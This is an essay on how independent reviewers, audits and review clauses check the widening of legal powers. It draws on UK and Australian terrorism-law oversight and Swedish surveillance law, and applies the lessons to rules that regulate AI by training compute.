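# Independent Reviewers and Mandated Evaluation as Checks on Expanding Regulation, with Lessons for Rules on AI Computing Power

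## What independent reviewers, audits and review clauses are, and how rules come to widen

Legislatures can use independent review, statutory audit and review clauses to monitor a power after granting it. They tend to adopt these checks when they are uneasy about a power but do not want to refuse it, such as a power to search travellers without suspicion or to collect telephone records in secret. The United Kingdom, Australia and the United States have used them mainly for counter-terrorism and surveillance, while the European Union evaluates its laws in almost every field.

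Much of the unease about legal powers comes from a suspicion that they will grow. Critics now have a similar suspicion about a newer kind of rule, which places legal duties on anyone who trains an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such rules are aimed at a few very large developers, but critics fear they will end up reaching anyone who owns or rents a powerful computer. Requiring reviews is an obvious safeguard, and the results of such requirements elsewhere can help show how much it would achieve.

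### Three ways of checking a power

A standing independent reviewer is a person or board outside the agency that uses the power, with a continuing legal duty to report on how the law works. In *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, Anderson (2014), who then held the British post, explained that the government chooses someone independent of itself, gives that person access to its classified files and security staff, and promptly publishes the conclusions whether it likes them or not. This combination of individually unremarkable features means ministers can no longer use their old defence that critics would agree if they had seen the secret evidence, because the reviewer has seen it. Anderson knew of only two governments in the world that accepted review on those terms. The legal basis for access differs even between the closely related British and Australian systems. In Australia, withholding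 a document from the reviewer is punishable by six months in prison, while the British reviewer's access rests largely on trust and convention.

A statutory audit is narrower than a reviewer's job, because the legislature orders an auditor to examine how an agency used a particular power over a particular period. In the United States this work usually falls to an inspector general, an official inside a department who audits and investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress. An auditor opens individual files and can count how many show that the agency broke the rules, which a reviewer working a day or so a week can rarely do.

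A review clause requires someone to evaluate a law by a set date or at set intervals. This ex post evaluation assesses what the law did, cost and achieved after it has been in force for a while. Often the evaluation is written by the department that runs the law, which knows the law best but has the least reason to find fault with it. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature votes to keep it. Such votes can become routine, even though a sunset clause looks stronger than a review clause. From 1974 the British Parliament had to renew its temporary terrorism powers every six months, and later every year, and according to Anderson no renewal debate ever ended in repeal.

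| | Standing reviewer | Statutory audit | Review clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A person or board outside the agency | An inspector general or other auditor | Usually the department responsible for the law |
| What they may see | Secret files and staff, by statute or by convention | The agency's records, down to single cases | What the department holds, commissions or hears in consultation |
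| To whom they report | A minister or head of government, then the legislature and public | The head of the department and the legislature | The legislature |
| What must follow | Publication and usually a reply, with no duty to obey | Usually a reply to the recommendations, with no duty to obey | Often nothing, unless the law also expires |

### How a rule widens

Scope creep is the widening of a power or rule beyond the purposes, people or activities for which its sponsors originally justified it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defined function creep, the closest concept in the law of data and technology, as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in what a data-processing system properly does. The change is imperceptible because each step looks like a little more of the same, and only someone who compares the present with a baseline, a recorded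 starting value, can see that it is a change in kind.

Three of the four forms of scope creep below are well-documented examples from the history of Swedish surveillance law. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi read the preparatory papers behind surveillance laws passed there from 1945 to 2013, and drew on them in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

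1. New purposes: in 1989 a Swedish committee found it hardly thinkable to turn the loosely justified surveillance of the terrorism act against serious crime in general, but a 2012 law gave police communications records, with no fixed level of suspicion, to prevent or detect any crime that could bring two years in prison.
2. New people: an act of 1973 allowed preventive phone-tapping of suspected foreign terrorists whom Sweden could not deport, usually three people a year at most, and a 2007 law extended preventive surveillance to the wider public.
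3. New agencies: in 2008 the government kept the police and security service from directing the military's interception of internet cables, and in 2013 both gained that right.
4. A threshold overtaken by technology: a reporting duty written for the computers of a national laboratory reaches a university department once such machines are cheap enough.

Unlike the other ways rules widen, an overtaken threshold requires no decision, because the text of the law stays the same while circumstances change. Something similar has happened in surveillance law. In the 1960s, telephone metadata showed which numbers someone had called from a landline; today it can show a person's movements minute by minute. Swedish legislators nevertheless kept repeating the same assessment of its effect on privacy, almost word for word.

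Data protection law's standard defence against new uses of personal data is purpose limitation, which bars whoever collects data for one stated purpose from processing it for an incompatible one. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, points out that it is not always clear which purposes are incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies can override the principle in the name of national security.

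Misuse differs from scope creep, which can happen while every official obeys the law. An official who demands records that the statute does not allow has broken the existing rule, and the remedy is discipline, better training or court action. Auditors check conduct against a rule, so audits are good at finding misuse but rather poor at finding a rule that has come to permit too much.

Not every expansion is creep. The useful question is whether legislators knew they were widening a rule when they decided to do so. A government may say plainly that it wants a new power, give its reasons and win a vote. In May 2025 Jonathan Hall, then Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, published a report that, according to the reviewer's office, led to a new tool for designating organisations in a 2026 act on state threats. Parliament could see what was being added. The Swedish changes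 were also made largely through legislation, but the 2007 law is an example of creep because of how the government argued for it. The government cited the 1973 act as a precedent, which made the new law seem no great departure, although the sponsors of the 1973 act had defended it only as an exception for a handful of people.

Alongside scope creep, Naarttijärvi's Verfassungsblog essay describes "safeguard rollback", in which the purpose of a power stays the same while the protections around it weaken. The 2007 law at first required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. An evaluation then found this standard hard to meet in practice, and in 2015 a looser test of "significant risk" replaced it. The test was looser still for people who belonged to a suspect organisation. In this case, review led to a weaker safeguard rather than to more restraint.

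### Computing power as a legal trigger

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers as it processes data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of these operations, usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure the total work done, like the distance a car has driven, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The paper gives the example of the A100, an Nvidia processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

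A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties apply to a model, a developer or a data centre. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. About a thousand A100 chips running at full rated speed would take a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and a hobbyist with eight would need well over a century.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds by arguing that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the rules would not burden anyone below the threshold. Regulators can also apply a threshold before training starts, because developers can estimate how much compute they will use before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use thresholds only as a first filter for deciding which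 models to examine, and to choose safety measures based on closer tests.

A know-your-customer duty, borrowed from banking, obliges cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to identify their customers and report certain uses. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues that a provider could do this from the details of a customer's order, without looking at code or data, but concedes that a customer's stated plans are hard to verify. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) is more optimistic, arguing that information providers mostly hold already can show whether a job is training a model or running one, and how much compute it has used. It envisions providers keeping records, then verifying what customers do, then enforcing the rules. A modest duty could grow in this way, and the paper calls privacy a critical challenge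 as the role expands. *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in a Harvard law journal, argues that the US government may constitutionally require reports of objective figures such as processing power used, but that forcing providers to build ways of decrypting customers' data would violate the First Amendment.

A rule meant for a few giant developers can come to cover ordinary users, partly because computation gets cheaper. As chips improve, the same money buys more computation, and Heim and Koessler expect startups and academics to come within the scope of a fixed threshold. A lower training cost does not make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP any riskier, and they see this trend as a possible reason to raise the threshold.

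Better algorithms, by contrast, let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a regulator who wants to keep covering equally capable models must lower the threshold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²² five years later, and the hobbyist's eight chips could do that in roughly six months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accordingly warns that thresholds may need very frequent updating. A fixed threshold slowly covers more people while missing more of the capable models, and lowering it to keep up with the models brings in even more people.

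Rules on computing power could also widen to cover inference, the running of a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all existing thresholds apply only to training. But a developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this can change the risk dramatically with no extra training. Covering inference would bring regulation much closer to ordinary users, because they run models. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and argues that if somebody did train a catastrophically dangerous model, containing it would mean monitoring even small clusters. The paper also suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards the cloud.

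Some campaigners go further and openly propose limits on individuals. If Anyone Builds It's *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* accepts that description and proposes making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a powerful chip of 2024. These proposals are made openly, so they are not examples of creep. They do show that people can fear the spread of rules without suspecting hidden motives, since advocates of strict limits have explained why the limits might have to reach small users.

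The fear also appears in law. Montana's legislature declared in its *Right to Compute Act* that governments increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions on private computing. The resulting section, Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), requires restrictions that infringe property and free expression to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers critics who had called a plan for tracking AI chips in America and China an "Orwellian dystopia". One reader replied that such a rule would be tolerable only if it were limited to hardware too powerful to run at home and the threshold were not a fixed benchmark that technology would outpace.

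### How to tell whether a reviewer restrained anything

Before crediting a reviewer's criticism for a government's later decision to narrow a power, one has to know exactly what the reviewer recommended, what then changed in law or practice, and how long the change took. One also has to ask whether a court judgment, a leak, the lapse of a law or an election explains the change better. A long delay means that the review was less effective, because the power stayed wide in the meantime, and that the reviewer's influence is less certain, because other causes had more time to arise.

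Britain's loosening of its terrorism laws in 2010–12 shows why rival explanations matter when judging a reviewer's influence. The government narrowed five powers in a period when two successive reviewers were at work. Anderson, who held the post for part of that period, had some reason to claim credit, but he traced two of the changes to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and said the main impetus came from the manifestos of the parties that formed the government. A reviewer can also contribute to a court's judgment. The European Court relied extensively on an earlier reviewer's reports when it ruled against British stop-and-search powers. In such a case, the reviewer's influence depends on whether the judges would have had the facts without the reviewer.

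Counting accepted recommendations is a poor substitute for this work. Reviewers make some recommendations that they fully expect officials to refuse, as Anderson admits, and officials sometimes do more than they concede in their bland replies. A reviewer could also get every recommendation accepted by asking for very little. The count would also miss legitimation, the effect by which a reviewer's approval can make a power easier to keep or extend.

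Deterrence is even harder to see. A minister who expects a critical report may never propose the wider power, or may drop a clause after a private conversation with the reviewer. Anderson describes this kind of influence and calls it undisclosable. If no bill appears, the public record contains no accepted recommendation and no change that can be dated. The record therefore over-represents the expansions that went ahead, and a reviewer who prevented several others would look less effective than they were. However, the record would look the same if the reviewer had prevented none. Evidence for deterrence has to come from other sources, such as a minister's later explanation of a withdrawn draft, or a change in how officials used a power while the reviewer's post was vacant.

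## The United Kingdom's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation

The British office grew out of emergency powers that Parliament kept renewing. In November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed a temporary law that let police hold terrorism suspects for up to a week and let ministers ban organisations. Ministers asked two peers, Lord Shackleton in 1978 and Lord Jellicoe in 1983, to examine how the powers worked. From 1984 they appointed someone to carry out annual reviews, so that members of Parliament could read a report before voting on renewal. The Terrorism Act 2000 made the powers permanent and ended those votes, but the annual reports continued. Section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006 now requires the Home Secretary to appoint a reviewer, who must report each year on the 2000 Act and may report on several related laws.

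The reviewer is usually a senior barrister who continues in private practice. The Home Office's *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026), an advertisement for the post, offered £202,800 a year for about three days' work a week and required the highest level of security vetting. Two of the three people on the selection panel were Home Office officials. Ministers made the final choice, and the reviewer can stay beyond the first three years only after "satisfactory appraisals". The Home Office therefore has a large say in who reviews its powers and for how long.

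Once in post, the reviewer has a good deal of freedom. By the reviewer's own account, the reviewer has access to secret material and to ministers, intelligence chiefs and police, and talks to people whom the police have stopped or detained. The reviewer can publish notes on bills, give evidence to parliamentary committees and argue with the government on the radio. But the reviewer cannot investigate individual complaints or order a remedy, and the Home Secretary does not have to follow the reviewer's recommendations.

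The Home Secretary also controls when the annual report appears. By law, she must lay it before Parliament "as soon as" she is satisfied that doing so will not prejudice a criminal case. Jonathan Hall, reviewer from 2019 to 2026, submitted a draft each November and expected publication early the next year. His report on 2022 came out in November 2024 and his report on 2023 in July 2025. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) said he regretted these delays. That report appeared in April 2026, sixteen months after the end of the year it covers.

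Gaps between reviewers can also weaken the check. Lander (2019) reported in *New terror watchdog appointed after six-month vacancy* that the post stayed empty for about six months after Max Hill left in October 2018 to become Director of Public Prosecutions. The latest handover was quicker. Hall's term ended in November 2026 and Rupert Jones took over that month, according to *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website*.

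Section 46 of the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 allows the Home Secretary to create a Privacy and Civil Liberties Board to advise and assist the reviewer, but no Home Secretary has done so. The reviewer has a senior special adviser, the law professor Clive Walker, but no staff.

### Stop and search, control orders and surveillance

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 allowed a senior police officer to designate an area in which constables could search anyone for articles connected with terrorism, without suspecting them of anything. A designation lasted up to 28 days and needed the Home Secretary's confirmation. From 2001 the police and successive Home Secretaries kept renewing the designation in London, so a power that looked local and temporary covered the whole capital for years. Alex Carlile, the barrister and peer who was reviewer from 2001 to 2011, accepted that police needed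 the power but repeatedly said they should use it less. But recorded searches rose from about 33,000 in 2004–05 to more than 117,000 in 2007–08. In 2009 Carlile wrote that he could see no justification for permanently covering all of Greater London.

The practice ended only after a court ruled against it. Police had searched Kevin Gillan and Pennie Quinton near a London arms fair in 2003. The two lost their case in the House of Lords in 2006 but won at the European Court of Human Rights in January 2010. The judges held that the law gave police too much discretion and contained too few safeguards, and they drew on Carlile's reports to show how officers used the power. That July the Home Secretary, Theresa May, stopped searches of individuals without reasonable suspicion, and in 2012 Parliament repealed section 44. Under the narrower power that replaced it, a senior officer must reasonably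 suspect that an act of terrorism will take place.

Carlile had asked for fewer searches rather than repeal, so the outcome went further than his advice. His criticism alone had not kept the number of searches down, but it gave the judges nationwide evidence that two people searched on one day could hardly have collected themselves.

From 2005 the Home Secretary could impose a control order on a terrorism suspect whom the state could neither prosecute nor deport. The order could include a long daily curfew and a forced move to another town, and ministers could renew it every year without limit. As reviewer, Carlile supported the orders but thought two years should normally be the maximum. In 2011 the coalition government replaced them with Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures, or TPIMs, which had a two-year limit and no forced relocation. This was part of the loosening of terrorism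 powers that David Anderson, Carlile's successor, attributed mainly to party manifestos.

After two men under TPIMs absconded, Anderson recommended in 2014 that ministers regain the power to move people away from their homes. He also recommended raising the standard of proof, so that ministers would have to establish involvement in terrorism on the balance of probabilities. Parliament made both changes in 2015. In 2020 a new government proposed lowering the standard to reasonable suspicion and removing the two-year limit on TPIMs. Hall saw no operational reason for the lower standard, and peers took up his objections. The government settled in 2021 for reasonable belief and a five-year limit. Hall probably softened this expansion, but TPIMs still became easier to impose and could last more than twice as long.

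The people under these orders have changed too. In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, her reply to Hall as Home Secretary, Mahmood (2025) still described TPIMs as a tool for dangerous people "who cannot be prosecuted" or deported. Yet of the four people under a TPIM at some point between December 2023 and March 2025, three had recently come out of prison. Ministers justified TPIMs for people the criminal courts could not reach, but the orders are increasingly used to supervise people those courts have already punished. This is scope creep, although the numbers are tiny and a released prisoner may well still be dangerous. It is visible because Hall described each case. He suggested, but did not formally recommend, that Parliament might require new or separate terrorist conduct before a TPIM could follow a conviction.

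Anderson's surveillance reviews had the most direct effect on legislation, and they also helped the government keep the widest powers it wanted. A 2014 Act required a review of investigatory powers, which Anderson published in June 2015 as *A Question of Trust*, with 124 recommendations. He wanted one comprehensible law to replace a confusing set of old ones, some of which the agencies had been using in ways the public did not know about. He also wanted judges to issue interception warrants. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 provided the single law but only partly adopted his proposal on warrants. Ministers still issue them, but a judge must approve them before they take effect.

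While the bill was in Parliament, the Labour opposition pressed for an independent review of its bulk powers, which let the agencies collect data about large numbers of people, most of whom they do not suspect of anything. Anderson's second review, in August 2016, examined whether the agencies needed these powers and left safeguards to Parliament. It found a proven need for three of the four powers and a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, large-scale hacking of equipment. Parliament approved all four that November, along with an expert panel on technology that Anderson had recommended. His access to secret case files made his verdict hard for opponents to dispute. This is the clearest British example of legitimation, although a reviewer who honestly finds that a power works almost inevitably helps to legitimise it.

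### The ban on Palestine Action

As reviewer, Hall twice advised against widening terrorism law when ministers were under pressure to act. After large pro-Palestinian marches in late 2023, he saw no need to legislate and warned of "excessive damage" to free speech (The Christian Institute, *‘Knee-jerk reaction to extremism threatens free speech’, says Govt’s top terror advisor*). In July 2024 a teenager with no clear ideology murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, and the prime minister later said the law might have to change. Hall (2025) responded in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* that the definition of terrorism was already wide and should not be extended, and the government accepted his advice.

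In July 2025 ministers used the unchanged definition of terrorism in a new way when they proscribed Palestine Action, a group that breaks into and damages the premises of companies it links to the Israeli military, above all the arms manufacturer Elbit Systems. Proscription makes it a crime to belong to an organisation, to invite support for it, or to display anything that arouses reasonable suspicion of supporting it. Ministers needed no new statute because the 2000 Act already counts serious damage to property as terrorism if it is designed to influence the government and advance a political cause.

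As the Court of Appeal recounted in *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a group of experts from across government agreed unanimously in March 2025 that the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, could ban Palestine Action and that the balance of factors favoured doing so. On 20 June activists broke into an air force base and sprayed paint on two military planes. Cooper confirmed the ban the same day. Both Houses approved it, and it took effect on 5 July.

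Police made 248 terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain in 2024. In the sixteen months after the ban on Palestine Action, they arrested more than 3,000 people in connection with it, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Many had held up signs to defy the law. Hundreds of prosecutions are waiting in the criminal courts. Keenan and Smith (2026) point out in *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action* that the charges have no legal basis if the ban was unlawful.

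The courts have disagreed about that. In February 2026 three High Court judges found that Cooper had misapplied her own policy on proscription and interfered too much with free speech and assembly. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed, though the Metropolitan Police said it would stop arresting people simply for showing support, Newswav reported. In June five Court of Appeal judges reversed the ruling. They accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on some people who feared that lawful protest might look like support for the group. But they gave great weight to the Home Secretary's assessment of the risk and to evidence that the group's attacks were getting more serious. The Supreme Court heard a further appeal on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved its judgment.

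The Court of Appeal held Palestine Action responsible for three terrorist attacks on property. Lawyers for Huda Ammori, the co-founder who brought the case, told the Supreme Court that these were three out of 385 actions over five years. The two sides use the same count but disagree about whether three attacks are enough to make supporting the entire organisation a terrorist offence.

Hall had little visible influence on the ban. He had attended almost every meeting of the government's proscription group since 2019 and found the internal challenge impressive. He postponed assessing the decision until his report on 2025, partly because the litigation was still running. On his usual timetable, that report would reach the Home Secretary in draft in November 2026, around the time of the Supreme Court hearing. An annual review is therefore poorly suited to a fast and disputed decision, even when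 the reviewer has attended meetings about similar ones.

Hall responded faster to a related proposal. In March 2026 the House of Lords added to a bill a clause that would let ministers designate "extreme criminal protest groups" below the terrorism threshold, with offences much like those that follow proscription. Three weeks later Hall opposed it in his *Note on New Clause* (2026). He objected to punishing people for their involvement with a group when national security was not at stake. He also wanted to protect the stronger power of proscription that already existed. He feared that courts would begin to ask why the government had banned a group as terrorist when a milder tool was available, and wrote that "losing control of the proscription power is damaging".

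### "Serious damage to property" and the placard

The ban led Hall to devote much of a chapter of the April 2026 report to the phrase "involves serious damage to property" in the definition of terrorism. Earlier law defined terrorism as the use of violence for political ends. The 2000 Act still covers serious violence against people but no longer requires violence, partly because ministers wanted to cover hacking and the contamination of water supplies. It also covers action that involves serious damage to property, but no court has yet settled what this means. In ordinary criminal law, damage can include water-soluble paint on a pavement. If the same meaning applies, only the word "serious" keeps the tactics of climate protesters outside the definition. Hall gives the example of someone pouring a can of paint very slowly over an artwork.

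Even "serious" is hard to define. It might refer to the cost of repair, and a court would then have to decide whether to count lost profits and whether to add together many small attacks on different branches of a bank. It might instead refer to danger to life or national security.

Hall still thinks it "unthinkable" to take property out of the definition completely. He follows Carlile, who argued in 2007 that blowing up empty schools or cutting off a city's electricity could terrify a population without injuring anyone. Guards, police and owners may also get hurt trying to protect a building. But Hall offers Parliament several ways to narrow the phrase if it wishes to.

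| Possible limit | What it would require | Model or example |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to people | The damage puts life or limb at risk, perhaps including those who respond to it | Canada and New Zealand |
| Scale | The damage exceeds a set value, or would ordinarily earn a long sentence | Three years' imprisonment |
| Method | The damage involves an explosion, or violence more generally | Bombing |
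| National security | The target has some connection with national security | A military base |
| Protest exemption | The law excludes protest that does not endanger people | Australia |

These limits would lead to different results. Spraying military aircraft could meet a national security test but fail one based on danger to people. The protest exemption would need a definition of protest. Hall tentatively distinguishes damage that draws attention to a cause, such as painting a bridge, from direct action meant to stop someone else's work.

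None of these limits appears among the report's nine formal recommendations, so ministers can answer all nine without saying whether the phrase should change. In the report, Hall set out the uncertainty and withheld judgement on the ban, but news coverage made his position sound firmer. *UK watchdog says counterterrorism law could hit protests, free speech*, a Reuters article by Tabahriti, reported that Hall had said the government risked stretching terrorism laws beyond their original purpose by using them against activists. A separate commission under Sir Declan Morgan, a former chief justice of Northern Ireland, was more direct than Hall. After a three-year review, it called for a tighter definition of terrorism, Middle East Eye reported.

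Hall also worries about people who oppose a ban without supporting the group. He asks readers to imagine a placard reading "I oppose genocide. I oppose the proscription of Palestine Action". Police had been arresting people whose signs declared support for the group, whereas this placard expresses only disagreement with a minister's decision. But the offence requires no intention to support anyone, and reasonable suspicion is a low threshold, so a prosecutor could argue that the placard makes its holder look like a supporter. Hall calls this troubling because people must be free to disagree publicly with the Home Secretary.

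He sees a possible solution in the wording, though he admits that this may descend into semantics. The suspicion has to be about the person, not the sign. When many people object to a ban for many reasons, objecting does not necessarily suggest support for the group. Marching through a town centre to oppose the ban on Islamic State might suggest it. The legality of criticising the government therefore depends partly on how many other people are criticising it, and a protester would find that rule very hard to apply.

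### Careful officials and modest recommendations

Hall was still "impressed by the care" with which police and the Home Secretary used their powers. He checked the one case in 2024 in which police delayed a terrorism suspect's access to a solicitor, and was satisfied. He did not find police misusing their special power of arrest. He thinks officials know that these powers are exceptional and "could unravel if abused", and that their nervousness about legal challenges is a useful restraint. But his praise is for officials' conduct, and the law they apply carefully may still permit too much. Hall insists that strong oversight is needed even when powers are used with good intentions, especially since courts only lightly question the facts behind a national security assessment.

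Schedule 7 of the 2000 Act, which lets police question travellers at ports without suspicion, shows why conduct and scope need separate attention. Police in Great Britain examined 35,004 people under it in 2014 and about 2,400 in 2024. Hall attributes the fall to better targeting, extra paperwork for longer examinations and officers' fear of criticism. Every border officer he spoke to knew about his 2023 report criticising the examination of Ernest Moret, a French publisher. This is unusually direct evidence that the people who use a power hear a reviewer's criticism, though it comes from the reviewer himself. The report cannot explain most of the fall, since the total was already down to 11,876 in 2018.

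Over the same period the examinations became more intrusive. Police formally detained about 15 per cent of those they examined in 2018 and more than 60 per cent in 2024, largely because copying and searching a modern phone takes so long. Almost everyone examined has to hand over a phone and its PIN. Hall observes that the typical examination now differs markedly from one twenty years ago. A bill before Parliament when he wrote would let police keep devices for 14 days instead of seven and extract data stored in the cloud. No figures are published for phone downloads or seizures. Hall recommended collecting them, which would provide the first baseline for this part of the power.

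Eight of the nine recommendations in the April 2026 report are requests for statistics, analysis or explanations, and the ninth is that the government consider clearer guidance for aid agencies. Mahmood promised to consider the recommendations carefully when she laid the report before Parliament (Mahmood, 2026, *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*).

Her reply to the previous year's report gives a better idea of what governments accept. She accepted seven of its ten recommendations, accepted two in part and refused one. In several of the seven, Hall asked ministers only to meet, consult or consider something, such as new legislation against AI programs designed to stir up racial hatred. In one of the two accepted in part, he recommended that judges decide whether people convicted before 2009 should count as terrorist offenders after release. The government agreed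 to this for police reporting duties, but kept the decision with ministers where it leads to lie-detector tests.

The refused recommendation was the only one that would have suspended a power. Hall had asked the government to impose no new TPIMs until legal funding for the court review was guaranteed to everyone who could not afford a lawyer. He understood that the authorities had refused funding in three cases since 2011. Mahmood replied that TPIMs "must remain responsive to operational needs" and promised an internal review of past funding decisions. Court challenges can expose mistakes. In one recent case, the Home Secretary agreed that a TPIM should be quashed because her officials had not told her important facts.

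Many of the proposals accepted by governments extend the law. Mahmood's letter listed earlier recommendations by Hall that ministers were putting into the Crime and Policing Bill. They included a wider police power to seize the flags of banned groups, an offence of displaying such items in prison, the removal of a defence for trafficking victims in more terrorism cases, and a new order meant to keep young suspects out of the criminal courts. Hall had reasons for each, and a reviewer whose job includes assessing effectiveness should point out gaps in the law as well as excesses. But a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of restraint when the accepted proposals include new powers.

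Governments can also ignore a reviewer's doubts about principle. Hall told a parliamentary committee that he was not convinced by a plan to make venue owners prepare for terrorist attacks. Parliament passed a considerably revised version in 2025, which applies to premises that hold 200 people or more.

### Offences that leave terrorism law

In the April 2026 report Hall also warned about powers spreading to areas of law where he could no longer review them. Terrorism law contains unusual "precursor" offences, which punish people before they have attacked anyone. One is possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill, which was before Parliament as Hall wrote, adapted this offence for use against people-smuggling gangs. Hall called this "escaping the ranch", a phrase he took from his adviser Clive Walker, and said the effects were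 unpredictable. Parliament had accepted such offences because of a serious threat to national security, and they could become normal against ordinary crime.

Immigration law has no equivalent of the terrorism reviewer. The offence can therefore be carried over without the review that helped make it acceptable, and nobody has a standing duty to compare its new use with the old. Parliament can avoid this by creating a reviewer along with new powers, as it did in the National Security Act 2023, which dealt with spying and sabotage by foreign states. The government gave the new reviewer's post to Hall as well, according to *Independent Reviewer of State Threat Legislation appointed*.

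A reviewer who is already in place can raise a problem before it becomes established practice, as a small example from Northern Ireland shows. Police there have special powers to stop people and search them for weapons under a 2007 law, which has its own reviewer, Jonny Byrne. As paramilitary groups move into drug dealing, police may be tempted to use those powers against ordinary organised crime. Hall and Byrne discussed this risk and saw merit in tightening the law or its code of practice to confine the powers to terrorism.

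Hall admits in a footnote that he has "not been immune" to the habit he criticises. His Southport review recommended a new offence, adapted from terrorism law, for people who plan mass killings without a terrorist motive, and the government accepted the recommendation. Without such an offence, police could struggle to prosecute someone who was preparing a massacre for no political reason. Exceptional offences tend to spread this way, because each new use addresses a real danger and has a respectable precedent.

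## Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor

Australia copied the British office but gave its reviewer a harder task. In 2008 a few members of Parliament proposed an "Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Laws", and two years later the government's own version became law as the *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* (Parliament of Australia, 2010). The British reviewer must report annually on the "operation" of the Terrorism Acts, the word Mahmood (2025) used in *Terrorism Legislation* when describing Hall's work. The Australian Monitor must also consider whether a law adequately protects individual rights, remains proportionate to the threat, and remains necessary.

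The difference matters most for powers that nobody uses. A reviewer of how laws operate can say almost nothing about them because there are no cases to examine, whereas a Monitor has to ask whether the country would be less safe without them. A power meant for emergencies may go unused for years and still be necessary, but the government has to explain why it wants to keep an unused power.

The Act also requires the Monitor to assess whether officials are using terrorism and national security laws for unrelated matters. This comes close to a statutory duty to look for scope creep. It would cover police using a terrorism power against car thieves, but not Parliament amending the law to allow that use.

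The Monitor can choose some subjects for review, and the Prime Minister, the Attorney-General or Parliament's joint committee on intelligence and security can refer others, according to the Monitor's office (INSLM). The Act also requires a few reviews. According to a Monitor's 2019 report, quoted in *Citizenship Stripping* (barnoldlaw, 2019), the Monitor can see all relevant material whatever its classification, compel answers, and hold public and private hearings. The Prime Minister must consult the Leader of the Opposition before recommending an appointment, which gives the government slightly less control than the Home Office has over the British post.

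Publication is also faster. The Attorney-General now has 30 days to table a report in Parliament, whereas the British Home Secretary has no fixed deadline. But the original Act set no deadline for a reply. The first Monitor, the Sydney barrister Bret Walker, sent reports to two prime ministers between 2011 and 2014, and neither the Labor government nor the Coalition government that followed it responded to them. Blackbourn (2017), a legal researcher at Oxford, counted 82 recommendations in those reports. Even so, Parliament adopted several of Walker's ideas in a 2014 law on Australians fighting abroad, including a power to suspend passports temporarily. In the same law, it extended powers that he had wanted it to repeal.

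### Eight years to repeal an unused power

One of those was a power of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence service. In 2003 Parliament gave ASIO two kinds of warrant for terrorism investigations. A questioning warrant forced a person to answer questions for up to 24 hours, even if ASIO did not suspect them of anything, and refusing was a crime. A questioning and detention warrant also allowed police to hold the person for up to a week. In the first decade, ASIO obtained sixteen questioning warrants and never asked to detain anyone.

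| Date | What happened to the detention warrant |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | Walker recommends repealing it and keeping the questioning warrant |
| October 2014 | Parliament extends both warrants from 2016 to 2018 |
| October 2016 | Roger Gyles, the second Monitor, repeats the call for repeal and proposes a new questioning power modelled on that of the national crime commission |
| May 2018 | The joint committee on intelligence and security also recommends repeal |
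| 2018–20 | Parliament keeps extending both warrants while the government prepares a replacement |
| December 2020 | Parliament repeals the detention warrant |

Walker deserves some credit for the repeal, because he had put the case for it on the record, and his successor and then the committee took it up. But the power had become irrelevant long before Parliament repealed it, so ASIO lost very little. Parliament would very likely have been less willing to repeal a power that ASIO used every month.

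The same 2020 law widened ASIO's questioning power to cover espionage and foreign interference as well as terrorism and other political violence. It lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14 in cases of political violence and let the Attorney-General issue a warrant without going to a judge. Police could still apprehend someone to bring them in for questioning. Walker had asked Parliament to remove the detention power because the country did not need it. Parliament removed it as part of a bargain that expanded the questioning power, which ASIO did use.

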